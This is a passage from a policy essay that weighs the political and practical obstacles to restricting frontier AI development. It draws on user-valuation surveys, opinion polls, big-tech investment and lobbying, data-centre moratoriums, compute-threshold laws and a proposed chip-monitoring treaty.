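Barnett offers no measurements of dependence, and he notes that job losses or misuse could lead the public to favor restriction. More usefully, he points out that restriction would be less disruptive if existing models kept running, as they would under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. This depends on inspectors being able to tell whether chips are running an old model or training a new one. Barnett writes that if governments did not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off, and users would lose their chatbots. The approach also requires governments to act before any existing model is too dangerous to run.

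### What users would want in return for giving up AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American AI users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. They surveyed 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. Each person received one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The economists used the share who accepted each amount to estimate how much compensation users would need.

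The median payment users would accept to go without AI for a month rose from $3.40 in 2025 to $11.40 in 2026 (one passage of the paper gives the 2025 figure as $2.27). The mean was much higher, at $98 in 2025 and $124.50 in 2026, because a minority value AI very highly. In 2026, 12% refused even $500. Counted at exactly $500 each, they account for $60 of the mean, or nearly half. Regular users had a median about $37 higher than infrequent users, and people who used AI for work valued it about $9 more than those who did not.

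In 2017 Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers estimated that the median American would need to be paid $17,530 to give up search engines for a year. That is about $1,460 a month, more than a hundred times the median for AI. The comparison is inexact because people may demand more than twelve times as much to give something up for a year as for a month, but this can hardly explain the whole gap. By this measure, the typical user in 2026 was far less dependent on AI than people were on search engines in 2017.

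Nobody received money for giving up AI, and people may not behave as they say they would. The respondents came from an online panel, whose members are probably keener on technology than most people. They may also have overlooked the AI inside search engines and other products they would have lost. The first two problems affect each survey similarly, so the trend is more reliable than the level. In a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024, the median was only 52 cents.

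Value per user has not risen steadily since then. It fell slightly between March and July 2026, according to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, an online tracker based on the same surveys. The total annual value to American users, beyond what they pay, still reached $183 billion, up from $116 billion a year earlier, and the growth since March came from new users. The total can be this large even if most people value AI very little. Collis and Brynjolfsson, in an article quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the total for 2024 at $97 billion, but their survey late that year found a median of about half a dollar.

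These surveys also measure how much money people would want to give up AI while everyone else keeps it, whereas a ban would apply to everyone. Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that this difference can matter a great deal for social media. American students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for four weeks if their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. Those sums can't be applied to chatbots, which are useful even to someone whose friends don't use them. But students and employees who use AI mainly to keep up with others might mind a ban for everyone less than giving it up alone.

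Politically, the minority matters more than the median. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that about 115 million Americans aged 18 to 64 use generative AI, and 12% of that is almost 14 million people. A group that large with a strong grievance could cause a government serious political trouble. The evidence therefore supports premise 3 to some extent for proposals to withdraw existing tools.

### What people say about slowing development

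Pollsters usually ask people about AI development rather than about losing chatbots, and the two questions get very different answers. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. According to Pew's 2025 report, 58% said not far enough and 21% said too far. Later polls have asked more directly about the speed of development.

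A poll's sponsor matters because sponsors influence the questions. Gallup ran a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America's position in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, commissioned its own poll that autumn. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reported the results in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

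The other polls in the table come from news organisations and a university. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which recruits its panel by random sampling. The university poll is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). El Balad's Arabic news report, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives its breakdown on speed.

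| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project | spring 2025, 3,128 adults | keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute | autumn 2025, 2,000 adults | when developers should build superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never |
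| Data for Progress | September 2026, over 1,300 likely voters | support or oppose the Sanders and Casar bill | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026, 1,202 adults | what should happen to the development of powerful AI | 30% pause, 47% slow down, 14% same pace, 5% faster |
| AP-NORC | September 2026, 2,140 adults | whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

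A think tank that wants America to lead in AI and an institute that wants a ban both found large majorities for caution, so the sponsor can't explain the overall result. The result also isn't simply a reaction to the alarming news of September 2026, when heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, because Gallup's survey was done more than a year earlier.

The choice of answers matters more, especially when polls ask about a full stop. Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a middle option, and only 30% chose a pause. Data for Progress asked for a yes or no on a bill that included a pause, and 68% said yes. Many of those people might have preferred a milder option if the firm had offered one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, likewise concluded that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

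Poll wording also changes how worried the public looks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, only 33% rated human extinction a "high" risk, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

The poll questions mostly leave out the downsides of restriction. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, but respondents may assume that slower development wouldn't hurt them. They might answer differently if told that a limit would delay a cancer drug or lower the value of a pension. The phrase "until it is proven safe" is also ambiguous, since some people may expect proof within months and others may think it impossible.

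Pollsters have covered competition with China better than any other drawback of restricting AI, but they asked about it separately from whether to slow development. Quinnipiac found that 69% thought it important for the United States to keep competing with China on AI. Since 77% wanted to pause or slow development, at least 46% of respondents must have wanted both. The two are compatible if China also slows down, or if America's lead is large enough that it can lose some of it. Many of these people may not have considered what they would choose if neither were true. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

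### Whether users disagree with non-users

Some of the support for slowing AI must come from people who use it, although premise 3 implies that the majorities would come mainly from non-users. By late 2025, 56% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, according to the survey by Bick and colleagues. Older people use it less, so suppose that half of all adults were users in September 2026. Even if every non-user told Quinnipiac that development should pause or slow down, they would supply only 50 of the 77 percentage points. The other 27 would have to come from users, so more than half of users would have to favor a pause or slowdown.

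Young adults use AI the most, yet in the ABC News poll 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. People under 30 were also more concerned than people over 60 in the AP-NORC poll. These results aren't conclusive, because the worried young people may be the ones who avoid AI, but they give no sign that familiarity makes people want faster development.

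Many people seem to judge AI's effect on society separately from its effect on them. Half of respondents in the ABC News poll said AI was good for them personally, but only 42% said it was good for society. Someone can like using a chatbot and still want companies to build the next one more slowly.

So far, the surveys on giving up AI measure attachment to current tools, and the polls measure opinion on stronger ones. Together they suggest that withdrawing current tools would greatly anger a minority of users, while a limit on new models would start with majority support. They are much weaker evidence of how well that support would survive a year of advertisements against the limit. Pollsters could learn more by comparing support for a ban on current chatbots with support for a limit that left current tools running.

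### How much an unimportant preference counts

Fewer voters prioritize AI than the economy or health care. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in October 2026, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote in the midterm elections, compared with 85% for the economy and 69% for health care. Respondents could name several issues, so the 35% may include people who vote mainly on other issues.

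When voters had to choose one issue, about four in ten named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues, including AI. The CBS News exit poll (2026) had the same top two issues. Republicans lost both houses of Congress, but Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes this to inflation, corruption and exhaustion with President Trump. The winners therefore have no clear mandate on AI.

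This makes another Quinnipiac finding hard to take at face value. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports that roughly seven in ten said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI. The question presented two candidates who differed only on AI. Real candidates also differ on petrol prices and abortion, and most voters will not abandon their party over a licensing scheme for AI developers. Even voters who did care would not know which party to reward, since Labow reports that 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

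A majority that cares little about an issue often loses to an organised minority. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on questions the public isn't following, because legislators then hear mostly from lobbyists. The polls are therefore good evidence that voters would tolerate limits on AI development, but poor evidence that they would punish a legislator for failing to pass them. The same indifference weakens premise 3, because if few people base their vote on AI, few are likely to vote against a politician who restricts a model they have never used.

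Local disputes over data centres show how this can change. Quinnipiac found that 72% of Americans, including 55% of Republicans, would oppose an AI data centre in their community, and Gallup found that 30% considered data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. WSHU reports that leaders in Connecticut and New York have spoken against data centres or approved moratoriums on them. Residents objected mainly to noise, electricity use and environmental damage, which are not reasons to limit what developers train elsewhere. But they had a particular building to oppose and a local official who could refuse it, and supporters of a national limit on training have so far been unable to offer voters either.

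## Whether the money invested makes restriction impractical

Investors probably have more to lose from a limit on new models than chatbot users do. The part of premise 3 that concerns investors is that companies have spent so much in expectation of stronger models that no government would accept the losses from barring those models. Peter Barnett similarly notes in *The Closing Window* that companies are building today's data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

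### How much money is at stake

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spend the most on data centres. Their capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as chips and buildings, came to $410 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost*. After they reported first-quarter earnings in April 2026, Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* put their combined plans for the year at as much as $725 billion. By the end of October the total had risen to about $750 billion, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*. The *Financial Times* put it at up to $740 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. These totals vary partly because some of the companies announce only a range,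 and they include spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45 billion more that quarter than their operations brought in. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that these three, Microsoft and the software company Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year. It also cites a Bank of America forecast that the largest data-centre companies could spend $1,163 billion in 2027. That is about as much as the four companies' spending for 2025 and 2026 combined, although the bank may have counted more companies.

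OpenAI has promised to spend a very large amount for a company of its size. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for computing. The following February, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't show whether the plans shrank, or by how much. OpenAI had not yet spent most of this money, and a company can renegotiate a contract or fail to raise the funds for it.

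Revenue is less well documented. Microsoft reported in April 2026 that its AI products were bringing in $37 billion a year at their current rate, more than double the figure a year earlier, according to City AM's *Big Tech results*. Microsoft, a listed company, published this number itself. Press reports of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in 2026 have relied partly on unnamed sources, so they are a weaker basis for estimating what a restriction would cost.

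### Money already spent and money still expected

A cost is sunk if nobody can recover it. The $410 billion that the four companies spent in 2025 is largely sunk, so a restriction could only reduce what the chips and buildings earn from now on. The 2027 spending isn't sunk, because the companies could still use that money for something else.

To see which revenue would survive, suppose governments barred the training of stronger models but left existing ones running. Take an imaginary company with Microsoft's $37 billion of AI revenue. It owns $100 billion of data centres and plans to build another $100 billion next year. Assume that 30% of its capacity trains new models, 50% runs existing models for customers, and 20% does other work, such as storing files and hosting websites. (These shares are invented.)

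The $37 billion would continue at first, because customers are paying for models that already exist, and so would the revenue from file storage and websites. The $30 billion of training equipment would lose its purpose, but the company could use its training chips to run models instead and serve 60% more customers. If demand kept doubling every year, roughly as Microsoft's AI revenue has, customers would fill that extra capacity in about eight months. The company would also cancel the $30 billion of training capacity planned for next year, which would hurt chip makers and builders but save the company money.

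Most of the loss would be in expected growth. Suppose investors had expected the company's AI revenue to double twice in two years, to $148 billion, but existing models could support only one doubling, to $74 billion. The restriction would remove half the revenue investors had expected, and the share price would probably fall sharply, but AI revenue would still be twice what it is today.

The example depends on its assumptions, especially that customers keep paying. In an article by a BBC reporter on MyJoyOnline, the technology critic Ed Zitron says that companies' margins might improve if they stopped training, but that their products would be "captured in amber" and Chinese labs would copy them. If he is right, prices would fall and even the $37 billion would be at risk, unless the restriction also bound Chinese labs.

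The share of computing used for training also varies widely between companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which only about $2 billion went on running models for users. A ban on stronger models would leave a company like that with far more idle equipment than Microsoft, but would also remove its largest expense. Lenders, unlike shareholders, would not have shared in the growth, but they could lose money if a heavily indebted data-centre company went bankrupt. A government would have more reason to worry about those losses than about a fall in share prices.

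Share prices can fall this far without any restriction on AI. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day in late October 2026, after its advertising growth slowed and it kept its spending plans. The four companies together lost almost $900 billion after their quarterly reports. These losses make it harder to believe that hundreds of billions is too much for a government to accept, although voters might accept losses caused by the market more readily than losses caused by a law.

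Investors could also withdraw on their own, which would leave less money at stake if a government restricted AI. But the government might then be trying to rescue the industry during a slump, and that would be a bad time to propose new limits.

### What the economy would lose

Governments have their own reason to protect AI investment, because it adds to economic growth, though economists dispute how much. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. That category includes a lot besides AI, and Furman's figure does not subtract imports. Gross domestic product counts only what a country produces, so when an American company buys a chip from Taiwan, statisticians add the price as investment and then subtract it as an import. After subtracting imports, Jan Hatzius, the chief economist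 of Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment had contributed almost nothing to US growth in 2025.

Furman also thought that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more. Both estimates are for 2025, and AI spending has risen a lot since. They also cover only building and equipping data centres. Any growth from people using AI at work could continue under a limit on new models.

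Politicians may care more about what they have promised than about an economist's estimate. A former British government adviser told the BBC that "there is no plan B" for growth if AI fails to deliver it. A government that believes this will be reluctant to slow the industry even if the losses would be modest.

### From investment to political power

Anyone who expects to earn billions from AI can afford to spend millions on elections. A super PAC is an American campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The AI industry's largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. It raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries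 after claiming early wins*. The four big companies planned to spend about 6,000 times as much on capital projects in 2026.

Leading the Future supports candidates in both parties who want a single national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state rules. In the primaries of early 2026, it spent more than $1 million supporting the Illinois Democrat Melissa Bean, who won, and the four Republicans it supported in Texas all won or reached a runoff. It also promised to spend millions against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who favoured stricter rules, and he lost his primary for the House of Representatives.

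The group did worse in the November general election. Most of the candidates it supported in competitive races lost, including Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina and the House candidates Laurie Buckhout and Aaron Flint, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Dozens of others won, but the group had given most of its money to people who were already likely to win, so their victories are weak evidence of its influence. The defeats aren't strong evidence that it lacks influence either, since Republicans lost heavily across the country for other reasons.

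Better evidence of influence may be the bills that legislators decide not to propose. Sacha Haworth, who runs a group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, told *WIRED* that Leading the Future had tried to frighten legislators away from AI safety altogether. This could work even if Leading the Future lost most of its races, because one well-funded defeat like Bores's is a warning to other legislators. Nobody has measured how many bills legislators abandoned for this reason.

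The industry also has well-funded opponents, some from within it. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe a rival network, Public First, which supports stricter rules and has ties to Anthropic. The two networks opposed each other in several primaries, then mostly stayed out of the general election. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million that he had planned to give in September. Several Democrats won after campaigning on voters' unease about data centres, including Gina Hinojosa, the new governor-elect of Texas.

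In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. That share is higher than in the earlier surveys, but the question combined AI with data centres and did not ask people to choose between issues, so the poll is weak evidence that voters would punish a politician over a limit on training.

The industry has tried hardest to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have prevented states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Supporters then tried and failed to add a similar one to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funding to states with laws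 it considered too burdensome.

Trump's executive order can't repeal state laws, and New York's governor signed a law on frontier AI developers days after it was issued. In 2026, the Trump administration was still asking Congress for a single federal framework. A Democratic Congress is less likely to pass one on the industry's terms, although a federal law that overrides state laws could also be strict.

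The 99 to 1 vote is good evidence that the industry can spend money on lobbying and still lose, but it doesn't show that the Senate would limit training. Some senators mainly wanted to keep state laws that protected children or musicians. Blocking a bill is also much easier than passing one, so a lobby that cannot stop the states from acting may still be able to stop Congress.

A few companies do most of the spending, which probably makes a restriction harder to pass but easier to enforce. LaC News24 reports that in 2026 Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $200 billion, Microsoft $175 billion and Meta $150 billion. Four companies are far easier to inspect than the thousands of farms or workshops that some regulators oversee, and each has a reputation and a great deal of property to lose by breaking the law. But four companies can also organise a lobbying campaign more easily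 than thousands can.

### Paying an industry to stop

Governments have closed costly industries before, and some paid compensation. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Germany shut eight of its seventeen reactors and set closing dates for the rest. The last three stopped in April 2023. The power companies sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay four of them about €2.4 billion.

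Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled on the claims in 2016, and it separated past spending from expected returns much as the example above does. Parliament had extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, months before Fukushima. The court held that the state owed companies some compensation for money they had invested because of that extension, and for part of an older allowance of electricity they could no longer produce. The state did not have to pay for the extra electricity the extension would have let them sell. Under a similar rule, AI companies could claim compensation for some of the equipment that a ban made useless, but not for the profits they had hoped to make from superintelligence.

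American courts would apply different rules. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, but courts seldom treat a regulation as a taking if the property keeps much of its value. Data centres would probably keep much of theirs if they could still run existing models. Congress could still choose to compensate owners, if only to weaken opposition to the restrictions.

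The German payment is less than half a percent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. If a government repaid them for 30% of their capital spending in 2025 and 2026, the invented training share from the example, it would pay about $350 billion, or roughly a twentieth of what the US federal government spends in a year. The true bill should be much smaller, because the chips would keep some value for other work and wear out within several years anyway. The cost would be enormous but not unthinkable, and it would grow with every year of further construction. It is therefore a stronger argument against waiting than against restricting AI at all.

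### Limits on data centres during the boom

Some American governments have limited AI investment during the boom. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most states now have at least one city or county that has moved to pause data centre construction. Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences* counts more than 30 such pauses in North Carolina since February. New York and Texas went further with statewide measures in the summer of 2026. The table shows how much each covered.

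| Measure | What it stopped | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| New York, from 14 July 2026 | state environmental permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year | smaller sites and applications that were already complete |
| Texas, from 3 August 2026 | new connections to the main state grid until an audit was finished | places on other grids, such as El Paso, and projects with their own power supply |
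| Texas, from 21 September 2026 | state environmental permits for all data-centre projects | permits resumed in November |

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres (Reuters, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). Maine's legislature had passed a similar bill in the spring, but the governor vetoed it. New York had little existing data centre business to lose. Its nine large data centres have a capacity of 205 megawatts, compared with 7,036 in Texas and 17,378 in Virginia (Getlen, *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, 2026). But developers had planned almost 9,800 megawatts more in the state, so the pause affected future investment far more than existing investment.

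Texas is a harder test because it is a centre of the boom and its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had welcomed the industry. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that he ordered regulators to stop connecting data centres to the grid until they had collected details of each project's finances, ownership, and use of power and water. At the time, large electricity users were asking for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres. Developers would surely never have built most of these data centres. Even so, Walton's *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (2026) reports that analysts at BloombergNEF thought the order put 20% of the US data centre pipeline at risk of delay.

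The order had large gaps. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that it could delay about 300 large data centres but did not cover many other projects. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reported that the state's agriculture commissioner, also a Republican, dismissed the order as "all hat and no cattle". Abbott narrowed these gaps in September by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits too. In October campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through, and the agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system.

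Abbott lost the election on 3 November, and the agency began reviewing permits again about two weeks later. Grid officials had heard from 93% of the 465 projects they asked for information, but their full findings were not due until 10 December, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reported that one of the first permits was for a $24 billion SpaceX project. Hinojosa has promised to impose a moratorium as soon as she takes office in January and to keep it in place until legislators pass stricter rules.

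The Texas case contradicts the claim that no government would interfere with so much investment. However, the state only imposed a delay of months, and did so over electricity, water and noise. Companies could also take their projects elsewhere, which is one of the main complaints about local pauses. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina argued that if their state didn't build data centres, Virginia or another country would. Developers have fought some of the pauses in court, and several local governments have withdrawn or replaced theirs, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

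None of these measures limits what a company may train in the data centres it already has. They also restrict the capacity to run chatbots as much as the capacity to train new ones, so they are a clumsy way to slow development. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 that would halt data centre construction nationwide until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. A national halt would stop companies from moving a project to another state, but it would also put far more investment at risk than Texas did, and Congress has not passed the bill.

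## Whether limits on training stronger models could be enforced

Stopping the training of stronger models while leaving existing ones running would be a better-targeted limit than a pause on data centres. Premise 4 of the objection to restricting AI implies that governments could not enforce such a limit. Their ability to do so depends largely on hardware.

### Why training is easier to find than use

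Peter Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, while the finished model can run on a few. Figures in the draft treaty by Scher and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works, allow a rough check. If chips reach half their theoretical speed, as the drafters assume, 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two hundred years.

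By contrast, a finished model fits on a portable drive. Barnett puts the leading open-weight models at around one terabyte. Officials would have to find every copy of a published model to stop people from using it, whereas to stop frontier training they would have to find a limited number of large sites that use a great deal of electricity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the same institute, rely on this difference in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a ban on advanced AI research but claim that "ChatGPT wouldn't have to go away". They expect most people to barely notice the ban, since few own large clusters of AI chips, though ChatGPT would change less often. They would also exempt medical AI, with oversight.

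Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this promise depends on inspectors being able to tell running a model from training one. It also depends on governments acting before anyone has built a dangerous model. Barnett considers a model dangerous if it could do much of the work of AI research, because its users could then make progress without large training runs. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor how models are run as well as how they are trained, and would lose most of the advantage of controlling training.

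### Duties that developers already have

Legislators have already written laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

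These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $400 billion, roughly the size of Alphabet, the maximum would be $12 billion. The Commission can also order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market.

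California's law, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from these larger companies, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a law on frontier developers.

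None of these laws caps the size of a training run. Europe's enforcement powers are only months old and New York's law has not yet taken effect, so there is little enforcement to judge. The laws do show that legislatures can agree on a threshold in FLOP and that developers can count their own training compute. But they rely mainly on developers to report that count honestly, and a government enforcing a ban would need a way to check it.

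Several groups have proposed international agreements that would go further. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to draw attention to risks of human extinction, compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). Four of the proposals give thresholds. One comes from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, one from Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and one from Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Koopmanschap.

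| Law or proposal | Lower threshold (FLOP) | Ban on training above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵: risk assessment, incident reports, security | none |
| California's law | 10²⁶: incident reports, safety plans | none |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵: licence | 10²⁷ |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵: licence | 10²⁷ |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none | 10²⁵ |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²²: approval and monitoring | 10²⁴ |

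Scher and colleagues would ban training above a threshold a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. They chose a low threshold partly because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system.

### How the proposed agreement would work

The draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would put a council in charge. Its initial members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. A technical body would do the daily work.

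That work begins with counting chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, place it in a declared facility and give the technical body a register of the chips. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay in place and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The threshold is 16 because a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

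Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. A developer planning a run between the two thresholds would have to show them its training code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Companies could keep training models that existed before the agreement, but only with up to 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Governments could not recall the published weights, but they might prevent large improvements to those models, since these take many chips.

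The hardest part of this step is distinguishing inference from training. Koopmanschap and Barten list cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and spot checks in which inspectors rerun work that a company has declared as ways to do this. Scher and colleagues hope that security features built into chips will eventually replace most of the inspectors, but expect robust versions of these features to take two to five years to develop. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this step reliable even before then, because inspectors could have the chips switched off as a last resort.

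The draft would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable or that undermines verification. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and look for signs of unapproved methods in the training runs they monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and inspectors could look for its use. It also predicts that AI systems will take over some of the research. Interviews would then be much less useful, because fewer people would know about the work.

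If a country broke the agreement, the others could respond with diplomacy, then sanctions, and in the extreme case by disrupting the project. Barnett says this could mean military force.

### The comparison with arms control

Scher and colleagues model many of these steps on treaties between rivals that distrusted each other. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) gave each other the locations of their weapons, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. A numerical cap also has precedents, including a 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

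Civilian nuclear power is a closer comparison than missiles. A missile has no everyday use, so a treaty can order its destruction. The International Atomic Energy Agency has to let a country run reactors while checking that it isn't diverting material to a bomb, much as AI inspectors would let a company run a chatbot while checking that it wasn't training a successor. But inspectors can weigh uranium and plutonium, which also leave traces that can reveal past work. A training run leaves a file, and every copy of that file is identical. Inspectors would therefore have to catch prohibited training while it was happening, or rely on logs and witnesses afterwards.

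The drafters concede that precedents show such measures are feasible but don't guarantee they would work. Most countries signed the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built the weapons, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. People usually count the treaty as a success because it kept the number of nuclear states low. The drafters' own standard for superintelligence wouldn't allow even one comparable failure.

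The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because the parties could not reliably detect them. Governments could likewise restrict only AI training runs large enough to detect reliably, and accept that smaller runs would continue.

### The chip supply chain

New chips are the easiest part of the system to control, because very few companies can make them. In the supply chain Koopmanschap and Barten describe, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. An inspectorate could therefore track nearly every new chip by watching a few companies, and a government building a secret factory would struggle to get the machines.

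Taiwan's position complicates any treaty, since China claims the island and most countries don't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and allows international inspections under an agreement with the United States.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to control. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. They think most of the rest could probably be traced too, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Locating chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI has found the buildings that house about 15% of the total, but it looked only for very large sites and used only public information.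 Governments could require owners to declare where the rest are.

### What export controls show

Since 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. This is the best available test of whether governments can control chips, and the results are mixed at best.

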